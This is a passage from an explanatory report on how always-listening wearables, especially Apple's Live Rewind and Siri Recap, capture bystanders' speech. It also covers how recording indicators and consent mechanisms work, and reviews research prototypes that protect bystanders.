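Efforts to prevent false activations can also create new data. Amazon gave the Echo a list of sound patterns, mostly from its own advertisements, so that a commercial containing the word "Alexa" would not activate speakers across the country. Schönherr and colleagues found that the Echo reported matches to Amazon, which could in principle use them to work out what a household watches. A Xiaomi speaker seemed to upload sounds that nearly matched its wake word for a second check, without turning on its light.

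### Live Rewind, from buffer to screen

Apple's Live Rewind and Siri Recap work without a wake word, so they have no false activations from misheard wake words. Both process sound in what Apple calls the Secure Exclave, a part of the watch's and phone's chips that is isolated from the rest of the system. Apple says nobody can access the sound inside it, including the wearer and Apple itself, and neither can the operating system or other apps.

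When Live Rewind is on, the watch stores sound in a buffer in its Secure Exclave, continuously replacing old sound with new, as Apple explains in a privacy paper quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch's new Audio Intelligence features work*. The buffer holds 15 seconds, according to Privacy Guides' *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* (2026). When the wearer double-presses the crown, the watch plays a chime, and the watch and phone transcribe the sound locally. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it, either of which sends it to Apple's servers.

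Apple says Live Rewind "only activates when you deliberately double-press the Digital Crown". This is true of the transcription, but the watch must already be holding the audio to show what someone said 15 seconds ago. Nick Heer, a technology blogger quoted in *Audio Intelligence* (Tsai, 2026), had the impression that the feature is always running in the background and gives its warnings only after the press, which is roughly how the buffer works.

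If the wearer never presses the crown, the device keeps a bystander's words for 15 seconds where nobody can read them, which seems close to harmless. But if the wearer presses it, the chime sounds too late for the bystander to choose different words.

### Siri Recap, from conversation to summary

Siri Recap takes a longer route. The table follows one conversation through it, using Apple's own account of who has access.

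| Step | What exists | Where | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech check | Live sound, which a small model tests only for the presence of speech | Watch | Nobody |
| Buffer | Raw sound of the conversation | Secure Exclave on the watch | Nobody |
| Transfer | Encrypted sound | Between the watch and the paired iPhone | Nobody |
| Transcription | Full transcript, then a condensed version | Secure Exclave on the iPhone | Nobody |
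| Summary | Condensed text and some context | Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers | Nobody, and the servers do not store it |
| Memory | Title, summary and key points | Siri app, with encrypted copies on the wearer's other devices | The wearer, and anyone the wearer shows or sends it to |

With Siri Recap, the phone transcribes the conversation, then removes filler words, repetition and anything that conveys tone, while keeping the topics. Apple designed the result to be less than half as long as the original. Apple also says that Siri Recap "doesn't produce a transcript", by which it means that the wearer never receives one.

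The television shows in the Dubois study averaged 131 words a minute. At that pace, a half-hour conversation runs to about 3,900 words, and Apple's servers could receive half of them, or almost 2,000. According to *Siri Recap im Alltagstest* (Bergmann, 2026), Siri Recap reduced Apple's quarterly earnings call to 16 bullet points in a test by Bloomberg's Natalie Lung. The servers therefore probably handle much more of what people said than the wearer sees.

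They also receive context for the summary, such as calendar events and the wearer's city, according to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026). This presumably lets the software title a recap "Budget meeting" instead of "Discussion about money". It could also link a bystander's words to an appointment that names them.

A bystander's privacy depends heavily on Private Cloud Compute, the servers Apple built to run AI models on personal data without retaining it. Apple says that outside security experts can verify this promise and that a wearer can export a log of the requests a phone or watch has sent there. A bystander has no equivalent log. *Apple's AI pitch will live or die by its privacy promise* (Preston, 2026) reports that Apple is expanding the system to run on Google's servers and says it will be just as private. Apple's documentation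 for Siri Recap doesn't specify whether any summaries will come from Google's servers.

Only the finished summary is kept. Bot Mutiny reports that it disappears after one, three or seven days unless the wearer saves it. Apple's deletion schedule doesn't apply to copies the wearer has exported to another app.

### Designs that send more

Most voice assistants have worked differently. Once activated, an Echo in the 2020 study sent the audio itself to Amazon, which transcribed it and could keep the recording. At the time, Amazon and Google customers could choose to have recordings deleted after 3 or 18 months, while Apple kept Siri recordings for up to two years under a random identifier.

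Apple's protections for Siri Recap do not extend to ordinary Siri requests. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, Apple stores transcripts of these requests and may review some of them, and the device may also send Apple the audio. The same watch can therefore send Apple a recording of its wearer asking about the weather but only condensed text from an hour of her friends' conversation. This difference is sensible because she knows she is talking to Siri, while her friends are not talking to it.

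A company that receives full recordings or transcripts can run larger models on them, investigate errors and give customers a more complete record. It may also lose this data in a breach, show it to reviewers or have to hand it over to a court. Bee stores transcripts, so it falls between the two designs.

Apple's restraint makes its feature less useful. Bergmann reports that Lung found the notes from Bee, a wristband costing about $50, much more detailed than Apple's. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) likewise concluded after two weeks of testing that the privacy safeguards limited what the feature was good for. A wearer who wants a reliable record of meetings therefore has a reason to prefer the product that keeps more of what colleagues say.

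### The strangers in the café

Apple says that Siri Recap uses signals such as how long and how intelligibly people speak "to prioritize conversations that you're participating in" over those of people passing by. Joseph Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, tested this over Thanksgiving weekend and the following Monday with the feature set to listen all day, and describes the results in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026).

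On the Monday, Cox chatted with a barista who did not know about the watch. About ten minutes later, a summary appeared that included the barista's trick for getting a cheaper copy of *Grand Theft Auto VI*. While Cox sat typing in a corner, the watch also summarised the barista's conversations with other customers about their holiday plans, what a group of friends had done while drunk, and the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. Cox had not consciously heard these details. At home, the watch had already summarised his partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call that his partner took in another room.

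When Cox asked about this, Apple repeated that the feature summarises the conversations most audible to the wearer. It said that at a lecture in an otherwise quiet room, for example, Siri Recap summarises what the lecturer says.

Cox was one reporter testing unfinished software, and he did not count how many conversations the watch correctly left out, so his test can't show how often Siri Recap includes strangers. It does show that the protection is weaker than it sounds. Apple promises to *prioritise* the wearer's conversations, which helps when the wearer and other people are both talking. Cox was sitting silently in a corner, so he had no conversation for the watch to put ahead of the strangers'.

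Better software might do better, but it is hard to tell a participant from a passer-by using sound alone. Loudness is a poor guide, because a friend murmuring across the table may reach the watch more faintly than a barista calling out an order. How long and how clearly someone is heard should help identify people who are just walking past, since the microphone catches only a fragment of what they say. These cues help much less with a barista who speaks clearly from behind the same counter all afternoon.

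A device could also listen for the wearer's own voice, since if she speaks every few sentences, she is probably in the conversation. But Apple chose not to have Siri Recap learn the wearer's voice, to preserve privacy, and this makes it much harder for Siri to tell when she is talking to someone, according to The Verge's Victoria Song. *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Song's watch even summarised TikTok videos playing on her phone as though they were events in her life. Siri Recap pauses when the wearer is listening through paired headphones, but it treats sound from a phone's loudspeaker like any other speech in the room.

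Recognising the wearer's voice would have excluded most of what Cox's watch picked up while he was typing, but it would not settle every case. When a barista finishes serving the wearer and turns to the next customer, the barista keeps talking, perhaps about the same subject, and the software has to detect when the wearer's conversation ended.

A student listening quietly to a lecture, as in Apple's example, and a man typing quietly near two strangers may produce the same kind of recording, in which someone else talks clearly for a long time and the wearer says nothing. The student has a legitimate reason to want notes and the man doesn't, but that difference lies in why each of them is there. Software that required the wearer to speak would protect the strangers but lose the lecture, which Apple evidently wants to keep. Other sensors might help, such as a camera that could show whom the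 wearer is facing, but the device would then have to capture more about bystanders to determine whether to ignore them.

### What "no recording exists" protects

Apple says that nobody can share, forward or demand a recording from these features "because no recording exists". The blogger Dr. Drang, also quoted by Tsai, asks whether a transcript isn't "a type of saving" and mocks Apple for saying that audio "flows" into the watch. Bot Mutiny reports that Cox considers a similar line in the Watch app disingenuous, because Apple explains elsewhere that the devices record audio and then delete it. Whether the law treats transcription as recording is a separate question.

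Deleting the sound is still valuable because a voice reveals who is speaking, and often their mood, health or accent, while the summary does not label speakers. If someone says something cruel in anger, nobody can play it back at a family dinner or post it online. If Apple's design works as described, a hacker who broke into its servers would not find a store of café conversations there. Fortuna, who extracts data from Apple devices for a living, wrote in *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* (2026) that he respected the engineering described in the privacy paper but remained sceptical about "the part of the problem that no chip design can fix".

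Much of that part concerns the wearer. Apple has shut out its own employees, other apps and most thieves, but the summary still goes to the wearer, whom the bystander may know. Many secrets are kept mainly from people the speaker knows. Someone in therapy probably has little to fear from an engineer in California but may have a lot to fear from a partner who reads a summary of the session. Cox's partner found out because Cox held out the watch. A jealous or controlling partner would have no reason to show it and could save the text before it expired.

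The missing recording can even leave the bystander worse off. Cox's partner said the summary of the therapy session was inaccurate, but with the audio gone, the partner's own word was the only evidence against it.

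## How people nearby are told that a device is listening

The barista whose words Joseph Cox's watch summarised had no way to know that it was listening. To prevent this, many devices have an indicator, which is a light, sound or other signal meant to tell people nearby that the device is listening. An indicator is useful only if bystanders notice it and understand what it means, and if wearers find it hard to disable. It must also come early enough for bystanders to change the subject, leave or ask the wearer to stop.

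A signal that does well on one test often does badly on another. A loud noise, for example, is easy to notice but gives the wearer a reason to disable it. The table gives rough assessments of the main kinds of signal.

| Signal | Noticed? | Understood? | Hard to disable? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording light | Often not | By people who know the convention | Varies by device | For a long video, but not for a photo |
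| Chime | Usually, in a quiet place | By people who know the sound | Yes, if there is no mute setting | Not for Live Rewind |
| On-screen animation | If the screen faces the bystander | If it uses words or a familiar symbol | Usually | Not for Live Rewind |
| Spoken announcement | By people who can hear it | Yes | No, if it relies on the wearer | Yes, if it comes first |
| Visible gesture | If it is conspicuous | If it is familiar, like raising a phone | Yes, if the device needs it to start | Often only just |

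### Recording lights

The most informative experiment on indicator lights tested the ones on laptop webcams. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues told 98 people that the study was about how people do tasks on a computer. The researchers then turned on each person's webcam for ten seconds without warning, once during a task on the laptop and once during a paper test on the desk in front of it. A blue light beside the lens came on both times.

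When the researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened, 28% of participants mentioned the light or the webcam coming on during the laptop task, and nobody did for the paper test. When given a list of possible events, 45% said a light had come on during the laptop task, and 5% said so for the paper test. The webcam footage supports these figures, since 49% looked at the camera during the laptop task and 4% did during the paper test.

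Many people who saw the light may not have understood it. Of the 44 who reported it during the laptop task, 20 did not also report that the webcam was recording, though some may not have realised that they could choose both answers. The researchers then ran a second experiment with 81 people, in which 44 of them also saw a large red camera symbol flash on the screen. The symbol was much easier to notice than the light, and 93% noticed it during the laptop task and 59% during the paper test. But it was no easier to understand. Only 25% said the webcam had recorded them during the laptop task, compared with 38% of those who had just the light, a difference that could easily be chance. Some people remembered only red arrows or shapes.

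The 5% figure does not estimate how many bystanders notice the light on someone's glasses. The people in the study sat much closer to the light than most bystanders would, but they had only ten seconds to see it. Someone who talks face to face with a wearer for half an hour has a better chance of noticing the light.

Later studies of camera glasses have mostly measured opinions. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 293 potential bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in China, after showing them where the indicator light was and explaining what it meant. Only 41% of the bystanders and 35% of the wearers thought such lights were sufficient. About four in ten bystanders chose each of four problems: the light is too small, people can cover it, it is hard to see in bright surroundings, and it means nothing to someone who doesn't know the product. Wearers gave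 similar answers, even though they have more reason to want the light to be sufficient.

There is also no common code for what the lights mean. One design that Wang and colleagues tested in interviews used white for video, green for AI and orange for livestreaming, which a stranger could hardly guess. A red light means the microphone is off on Amazon's Echo speakers, but it means recording on many cameras.

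In September 2021, soon after Facebook (now Meta) launched its first camera glasses with Ray-Ban, the Irish and Italian data protection authorities questioned whether the glasses' light was an effective way to tell people they were being recorded. They noted that people can usually see when someone is filming with a phone, but these glasses had only a very small light. Facebook had not shown them that it had tested the light thoroughly in the field. The regulators asked the company to demonstrate that the light was effective and to run a campaign alerting the public to the glasses.

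This was a sensible request, and an experiment like the webcam study could have answered it. Meta made the light larger on its next glasses, in 2023, and designed the camera not to start recording if the light is covered. These changes address two of the complaints in the Chinese survey, but they don't help a stranger who sees the light and doesn't know what it means.

Some wearers also get around the light. In October 2025, 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was charging $60 to disable it on Meta's glasses while leaving the camera working. Most wearers probably won't have their glasses modified, so the light still discourages them from filming secretly. But bystanders who have heard of such modifications can no longer be sure that nobody is filming when the light is off.

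### Why a light that is always on tells people little

A recording light is informative only if it is sometimes off, as on a video camera, where it shows whether the camera is filming. A light wired to the microphone of an always-listening device would stay on all day, so it would show a bystander only that the device had power. She could not tell whether the device was waiting for a wake word or transcribing her, or whether it was capturing her or the person beside her. Always-on body-worn cameras cause similar doubt, since their shape makes it hard for people to tell whether they are in the frame, as Koelle, Wallbaum and colleagues (2019) point out.

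A light probably also attracts most attention when it comes on. In the webcam study, everyone who looked at the camera during the laptop task first did so within four seconds, although the test ran for another six. This short test suggests that someone who joins a conversation after the light has come on is less likely to notice it. If half an office wore such lights all day, people would presumably learn to ignore them, as most have with cookie notices.

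The Echo avoids this problem by lighting up only when it activates. That is a reasonable compromise for a device that waits for a wake word, but it would work less well for ambient capture. If Siri Recap turned on a light whenever the watch detected speech, the light would be on during nearly every conversation, including those the software later left out of its summaries.

### Apple's chime, and its absence

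Apple gave Live Rewind three signals. The watch plays a chime even if it is on silent or connected to headphones, an animation with a microphone symbol fills the display, and the wearer has to double-press the crown. The chime is therefore hard to disable, and someone across the table should hear it unless the room is loud. Few people will know what it means at first, but that could change if the feature becomes common, as it did with the shutter sound that phones sold in South Korea make under a 2004 industry standard.

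The chime plays too late to warn people before the watch captures their words. By then, the buffer already holds about 33 words, assuming people talk at the pace of television dialogue. The speaker may still have time to ask the wearer not to save the text. Apple could hardly make the chime play earlier, because the watch cannot predict when its wearer will want to rewind. If it chimed when the wearer first enabled the feature, only the people with her that day would hear it.

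Apple's watch makes a noise when it shows its wearer 15 seconds of speech, but Apple lists no sound, light or gesture to alert bystanders to Siri Recap. Fortuna makes the same comparison and finds that Siri Recap has "no equivalent tell". Siri Recap can take notes through every working day, and the watch's notices about scheduled sessions go only to the wearer.

The difference is plausibly justified, because Live Rewind can show people's exact words while Siri Recap produces only a summary, and a watch that chimed at the start of every conversation would be too annoying to wear. But a summary still records what people said, and the barista had no more reason to expect a summary than a transcript. The annoyance of a chime also doesn't rule out quieter signals, such as a symbol on the watch face that others could learn to recognise.

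### Screens, announcements and gestures

Live Rewind's animation mainly helps people who can already see the watch. When the wearer turns her wrist to read the text, the screen often turns away from the person who spoke. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea of a headset with a bright message such as "Recording in Progress" across the front. The message is much easier to understand than a light, but one wearer in Wang's interviews said an outward-facing display would spoil the glasses' appearance so much that he wouldn't buy them.

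Bukhari and colleagues focused mainly on people who are too busy to notice a signal, such as someone filling in a form at a bank. Participants rated purely visual signals as not very useful in these situations, and preferred combinations that added sounds or alerts on the bystander's own phone. This evidence is weak. Only seven students took part, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 28, and the students rated written descriptions instead of working devices. Still, the result fits the webcam study, in which people absorbed in a paper test almost never saw the light. A phone alert could reach someone wearing headphones, but phone makers would have to let strangers' devices send it.

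A spoken announcement is the clearest signal. If the wearer says "my watch is taking notes, is that all right?" before the conversation starts, the other person knows what is happening and can object. Wake words also give some notice, though only incidentally, because anyone who hears "Hey Meta, take a picture" can guess what comes next. Ambient capture needs no wake word, so people nearby lose that clue. The wearer would have to repeat the announcement to everyone who joined the conversation, and she might forget. The device could play an announcement instead, and half of the researchers in Wang's interviews favoured audio alerts for places such as offices, but one wearer called a sudden loud voice "so awkward".

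Before camera glasses, people who wanted to film someone usually had to raise a camera, which signaled to others that they were filming. Wearables largely lack this signal. In *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* (2020), 90 people watched a video from the viewpoint of someone passing a person with a GoPro, a small but conspicuous camera, and another 90 watched one with a camera on glasses. In the GoPro group, 87% said the camera was easy to notice, compared with 16% of the glasses group. The glasses group was also slightly more uncomfortable with the idea of a wearable camera recording them.

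Designers can bring some of the gesture back. Tussa and Heredia (2026), in *The Pen*, built an assistant that looks like a pen and sits behind the ear. The wearer puts it on for a task and takes it off afterwards. The six people who tried it saw taking it off as a clear end, but putting it on did not always feel like a start, and one felt that the session began only after pressing the device. All six were wearers, so it isn't known whether bystanders, who could easily mistake the device for an actual pen, would read the gestures the same way.

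One advantage of taking a device off, rather than relying on a light, is that bystanders can see the wearer remove it. A shutter over a camera lens is similarly convincing. Microphones have no real equivalent, because a microphone in a pocket may still pick up speech.

### Takhshid's case for "privacy frictions"

Companies have little commercial reason to add signals that annoy their customers, so some lawyers want to make such signals mandatory. In *Wearable AI, Bystander Notice, and the Question of Privacy Frictions* (Takhshid, 2024), a law professor at the University of Denver argues that regulators should require "privacy frictions" in wearable AI with audio and video recording. These are noticeable, tangible steps that alert a reasonable bystander and give them a chance to object. If the bystander doesn't object, the law would presume consent.

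Takhshid limits the duty to alert people to those whose information the device is collecting, so a wearer would not have to alert everyone in the street. She would also let the method of alerting them vary between devices and change over time. She notes that Meta's light is not really a friction, since it doesn't slow the wearer down, and that it fails when the bystander is blind or otherwise can't see it. A better example comes from the startup Rewind, later renamed Limitless, which considered storing only the voices of the customer and of people who had agreed aloud. Even that has gaps, she writes, because a child might be in the room.

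Rewind's other idea was to keep only text summaries. Takhshid observes that a company that does this does not ask bystanders for consent, because it stores none of their audio. Apple has since taken a similar approach with Siri Recap. A law that required signals only from devices that store recordings might therefore not cover Siri Recap.

Lawmakers have proposed narrower versions of the idea. A 2009 bill in the US Congress would have required phone cameras to make a shutter sound, but it did not pass. California's governor vetoed a more recent bill that would have required an indicator.

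One objection is that mandatory signals would burden disabled wearers most. Someone with poor hearing may need Live Rewind many times in one dinner, and each use would interrupt the conversation with a chime that she might not hear herself. A blind person whose glasses describe the room would draw attention with every description. If disabled wearers were exempt, bystanders could no longer assume that the absence of a signal meant no device was listening, and wearers might have to prove a disability to use their own devices.

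A fairer rule might require a signal when a device keeps something, but not when it only helps the wearer follow what is going on. A wearer could then read a missed sentence and let it disappear without triggering a signal. Apple has done nearly the opposite, since Live Rewind chimes even if the wearer saves nothing, while Siri Recap silently keeps a summary for days.

The more basic objection is that notice is not consent if the person can't refuse. One of the wearers in Wang's interviews asked, "I know, but can I stop it?" Takhshid compares her proposal to contracts inside a product's box, which some courts enforce if the buyer had a reasonable chance to read the terms and return the product. She acknowledges that critics call the buyer's consent a fiction, and that a bystander would not be giving "true consent" to everything the device does with their data. But the comparison is generous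 to her proposal, because a buyer can return the product, while a barista who hears a chime can only stop talking to a customer or start an argument with one.

This is a good reason not to treat a chime as permission, but a weak reason to leave the chime out, because people can't object to a device they don't know about. Even someone who objects may not be able to tell whether the device has stopped listening. Ahmad, Farzan and colleagues (2020), in *Tangible Privacy*, point out that home cameras and voice assistants often lack a "real" off button, so a guest who asks the owner to turn one off has to take the owner's word that it is off.

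## Whether people nearby can consent

With a perfect indicator, a barista would be informed that a customer's watch is taking notes, but valid consent must also be specific, freely given and revocable. Which condition is hardest to meet depends mainly on the bystander's relationship to the wearer.

### From the café to the home

Strangers at the next table in a café can't consent to Siri Recap because nobody has told them about it.

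A friend at dinner is easy to inform and can refuse, if a little awkwardly, but it's harder to tell what her consent covers. If she agrees at seven o'clock that the watch can take notes on their holiday plans, she hasn't obviously agreed to a summary of what she says about her marriage at ten. Researchers run into the same problem. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) used an existing collection of recorded meetings to test an assistant that listens to a conversation and offers hints to one participant. The paper acknowledges that the people recorded had agreed to research on meetings, but not to a study in which their remarks would prompt somebody else's assistant. If formal research consent doesn't cover a new use, informal agreement at dinner probably doesn't either.

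An employee whose manager wears the watch may know exactly what it does and still not be free to refuse. In the Chinese survey by Wang and colleagues, 35% of potential bystanders said they would passively accept camera glasses in a work setting, compared with 10–15% in other settings. The researchers suggest that workplace dynamics discourage resistance. Some people may also mind less, since someone usually takes notes in meetings anyway.

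A young child may not understand an explanation of the device and can hardly refuse a parent or teacher, so the child's consent is neither informed nor freely given. Apple requires users of Siri Recap and Live Rewind to be at least 18, but the features can still capture children's speech. A parent would normally decide for the child, but at home the parent may be the one wearing the device, and at school or a friend's house the parent isn't there.

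A partner at home knows about the watch and can object to it, but would find it hard to withdraw consent later. Being in another room did not stop the reporter Joseph Cox's watch from summarising part of his partner's phone call. The summary is also stored on the wearer's devices, where the partner cannot control it. *Your Home Remembers* (2026), which describes a prototype memory assistant for households, lists what such a system would need before real use, including informed consent from everyone involved, private modes, and separate permissions that stop one resident from reading another's sensitive information. Siri Recap has one user, so it has no equivalent of those permissions. In a controlling relationship, the partner's original agreement may not have been free either.

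### What bystanders say they want

Wang and colleagues asked the potential bystanders and wearers in their survey to imagine camera glasses in six situations: a street, a shopping mall, a work meeting, a hospital, a private party and a gym. On a seven-point scale, wearers rated recording as more reasonable than not in all six, with averages ranging from 5.92 for filming travel companions on a street to 4.17 for filming a workout among strangers in a gym. Bystanders' concern averaged 5.07, compared with 4.59 for wearers, and was highest in the gym, at 5.46.

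The researchers also asked bystanders what they wanted to know and what protection they expected, and asked wearers what they would provide. Across all the situations, the two groups differed significantly on only two of the ten items. Bystanders wanted more control over the sharing of recordings, and more prior consent, than wearers would give. In the gym, the gap was 1.04 points for sharing and 0.81 for consent. These are differences of degree, and many wearers seemed quite willing to ask for consent, at least when answering a survey.

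Depending on the situation, 65–90% of bystanders said they would do something about being filmed. The most common response was to avoid the camera, which 52–80% chose, while 26–51% would ask the wearer to stop. A company that counts only spoken objections would therefore miss much of the opposition. These figures are people's predictions of their own behavior, and they may act less boldly than they expect. The researchers recruited the bystanders through university mailing lists, and more than 80% of the participants had a degree. The survey also asked about cameras, which people can avoid by turning away, whereas they can avoid a microphone only by saying less.

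Greater familiarity with the glasses may not reduce the difference in privacy concern between wearers and bystanders. Wearers who knew the glasses better were less concerned, but bystanders were about equally concerned however much they knew.

Consent also depends on what the device does with what it captures. O'Hagan, Saeghe and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Enhancing Technology and Everyday Augmented Reality*, surveyed 102 people about headsets that overlay digital images on the wearer's view. For each of 11 things such a headset might do, from ordinary microphone use to recognising faces and estimating emotions, participants said whether it should include them without asking, include them unless they withdrew, exclude them unless they agreed, or exclude them altogether. They answered separately for wearers who were close friends, friends, familiar strangers, strangers, and strangers with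 accessibility needs.

More than 80% of participants wanted to be excluded by default when a stranger's headset recorded in 3D, inferred emotions or thoughts, or measured physical signs such as pulse. About three-quarters were at least somewhat concerned about a stranger's headset identifying them, and some thought this should be illegal. Ordinary camera and microphone use was not among their greatest concerns. Participants were more relaxed about changes to what the wearer saw. Over half would let anyone's headset remove them from the wearer's view by default, and nearly 70% would let a friend's headset apply a filter to their appearance.

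A person who accepts a recording may still object to what software infers from it. More than half of the participants hadn't known that a headset could infer emotions or physical state, and people can't give informed consent to an inference they don't know is possible. The same applies to microphone recordings, which software can use to produce a transcript, match a voice or guess someone's mood.

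O'Hagan and colleagues recruited mainly through channels for people interested in virtual and augmented reality, and about 80% of the participants were under 35. This group probably likes such devices more than the public does, yet nearly 70% ended the survey at least somewhat uncomfortable with everyday use of the headsets in public. But they had just read a list of the most alarming uses.

### The cost of asking

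Suppose a wearer comes within range of 60 people in a day and spends 15 seconds asking each for permission. That takes 15 minutes even if everyone agrees. If six refuse and she spends another minute with each, turning the feature off and asking whether they mind her turning it on again later, the total is 21 minutes.

The requests also take up bystanders' time. If a barista serves 300 customers a day and one in ten wears a listening device, he answers 30 requests, which takes seven and a half minutes at 15 seconds each. If every customer wears one, he spends an hour and a quarter of his shift answering requests, and would probably start saying yes without thinking.

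An app could send a permission request to the phone of each person nearby. Wang and colleagues interviewed ten researchers and designers and ten experienced wearers of camera glasses about this and 11 other ways to protect bystanders. The wearers gave it 5.8 out of 7 for protecting privacy but 2.6 for convenience. One of them imagined sending requests to 100 people at a tourist site and said, "The moment I wanted to capture would be gone."

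But most of the 60 people barely speak to the wearer. If she has a real conversation with eight of them, asking those eight for consent at 15 seconds each takes two minutes. Asking adds 50% to a 30-second coffee order, but only about 0.4% to an hour-long dinner. She therefore has good reason not to ask everyone in a queue, but she can easily spare the time to ask a friend or a colleague. Realistically, her device will either capture the people in the queue without their consent or leave them out.

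### Who has to ask

The makers of these devices mostly leave it to the wearer to ask bystanders for permission. Apple tells customers "You're in control" and makes each of the watch's listening features opt-in, but only the wearer opts in. Apple also advises wearers to consider the people around them, without giving them a way to obtain those people's consent. As Fortuna observes, bystanders "get no consent mechanism". Google did much the same in 2014 when it told testers of Glass to ask permission before filming.

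This makes some sense, because the wearer is in the room and knows, as Apple doesn't, whether the man opposite is a friend, a patient or a job applicant. But Apple decides how easy it is for her to forget to tell people. It lets her schedule Siri Recap for every working day, and it could instead have the watch remind her to tell them before each meeting.

Apple is stricter with its own staff. Apple's *Myna Third-Party Participant Notice* (2026) covers outsiders who attend meetings where Apple employees use a tool called Myna. If an outsider objects, the employee must either turn Myna off or let the outsider leave and provide a reasonable way to catch up afterwards. The notice also prohibits secret recording. It treats anyone who stays as agreeing to its current terms, which is a weakness because a supplier who needs Apple's business may not feel able to leave. The supplier can still object,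 and the employee must then respond. A meeting is much easier to manage than a café, but Siri Recap is also meant for team meetings, and Apple's advice to wearers contains no such rule.

Without a rule, bystanders depend on the wearer's conscience. In Wang's survey, 62% of wearers named moral responsibility as a reason to adopt protective practices, while 39% named legal requirements. The same wearers were less willing to ask for consent beforehand than bystanders wanted them to be, and the gap was especially wide in the gym.

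### Keeping only the wearer's voice

If asking everyone is impractical, a device could try to capture only the person who has agreed. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Srivastava, Basu and colleagues, 2026) presents CONCORD, a system that does this. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an assistant on their phone. Alice suggests meeting at 8 a.m., and Bob says, "Okay, I'll see you there."

1. Bob's phone compares the sound with his voice in overlapping two-second windows and keeps only the parts that match. His transcript contains his reply but not Alice's suggestion.
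2. A language model tries to work out what "there" means from his earlier remarks, location and calendar.
3. The model looks for important details that are still missing, such as the time. The researchers gave it rules for this. A medicine, for example, needs a name, a dose and a frequency.
4. Bob's assistant sends a narrow question to Alice's assistant, which has kept only her side of the conversation.
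5. Alice's assistant estimates how close the two are from signs such as first names, titles and shared references, and judges how sensitive the answer is. It then answers in full or in part, signals Alice privately to ask for approval, or stays silent.

The researchers tested the voice filter on 232 YouTube recordings. It wrongly accepted 0.8% of the sound it should have rejected. At that rate, an hour of other people's speech would leave about 29 seconds of it in Bob's transcript. The filter also missed about 12% of the owner's own speech, a price the researchers accepted to protect other people. (The paper also reports a true positive rate of 99.2%, which is incompatible with missing 12%. It is probably the share of other people's speech that the filter correctly rejected.)

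The researchers tested CONCORD's later steps on two-person dialogues written by a language model. CONCORD found 91.4% of the missing details. It shared information in 86% of the cases where sharing was appropriate, and withheld or masked it in 97% of the cases where it was not. Real conversation is messier than these dialogues, and the researchers did not test groups, where people interrupt each other and it is harder to tell whom a remark refers to.

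In the café, nearly all the benefit comes from the first step, which leaves out the strangers. The rest of the system requires both people to have compatible assistants that can find each other, which the researchers list as unsolved. Without that, Bob gets only half of the conversation. The filter also can't remove what the wearer repeats. If the customer wearing the device says, "I'm so sorry your sister is ill," her own words put the barista's secret in her transcript.

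CONCORD protects people least from those closest to them. Under its disclosure rules, an assistant that classifies two people as intimate reveals even highly sensitive information without asking its owner. This suits a happy couple sharing details of a doctor's appointment, but it is the wrong default for someone with a controlling partner. The software infers intimacy from signs like "babe" and references to the bedroom, which may also occur in a controlling relationship.

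A less protective approach captures everyone's speech and trains the model not to discuss bystanders. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) trained two models to refuse questions about bystanders when instructed to, using 3,768 mixtures of voices and about 75,000 questions, half of them about a bystander. This training could stop an assistant from telling its wearer about people at the next table. But the microphone would still capture their speech, and anyone who has the audio could give it to a model without that training.

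### Blurring people until they agree

Camera glasses can reverse the usual default by hiding bystanders' faces unless they agree to be shown. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (Khawaja, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) describes SITARA, a system in which the glasses detect each face and blur it before storing the video. They also save an encrypted copy of the face and an encrypted numerical description of it. The wearer's phone can put a synthetic face over the blur to make the video look more natural. Restoring the real face requires an outside service that the wearer and bystander must both trust. The service compares the description with those it has on file. If it finds a match and that person agrees, it releases a key that the phone uses to decrypt the face.

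Strangers who have never heard of the system do not have to refuse. This is much better than presuming consent from silence, but it depends on the glasses finding every face. According to the project's code repository, SYSNET-LUMS's *Consent-Driven Privacy for Smart Glasses*, SITARA detected 99.7% of faces with one in view and 91.7% with five. EgoBlur, an existing face-blurring tool, detected 96.9% with five. SITARA is therefore most likely to leave someone visible in busy places, where asking for consent is least practical.

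SITARA also uses a lot of power. On the prototype, which ran on a small Raspberry Pi computer, average energy use for the test videos rose from 40 joules without protection to 67 with blurring and 112 with synthetic faces as well. One wearer in Wang's interviews said her glasses could already record only "four 10-minute videos before battery death". The team simulated the outside service, so nobody has shown that it would work at scale. The service would also need to store face data about everyone who might want to be visible, which would be valuable to thieves and the police.

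The team interviewed nine wearers and nine bystanders for a companion study, *See Me If You Can* (2026). The bystanders considered the default protection essential and wanted stronger anonymisation. The wearers liked having a more acceptable way to record, but they found the results visually limiting and wanted to turn the system on only in some situations. If wearers could do that, bystanders would again have to guess whether the system was on.

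The bystanders had a point about anonymisation, because software can recognise people by their clothes, build and walk. *MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) covers each person's whole body with a grey rectangle. When the researchers tried to identify people from the rectangles, they succeeded 10.9% of the time, about the same as chance. MIRAGE can also replace each person with an animated figure, but it must then send a simplified version of their movements to a remote server. Software trained on those altered movements identified people 26% of the time, down from 90%. Chance was about 2%, judging by the reported figures, so the movements still revealed a good deal about who people were. The grey rectangles are safer, but few people would want them in their holiday videos.

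Neither system is designed to hide voices, and blurring has no close equivalent for speech. A bystander's face is usually a small part of a holiday video, but their words may be half of a recorded conversation.

### Signals that mean no

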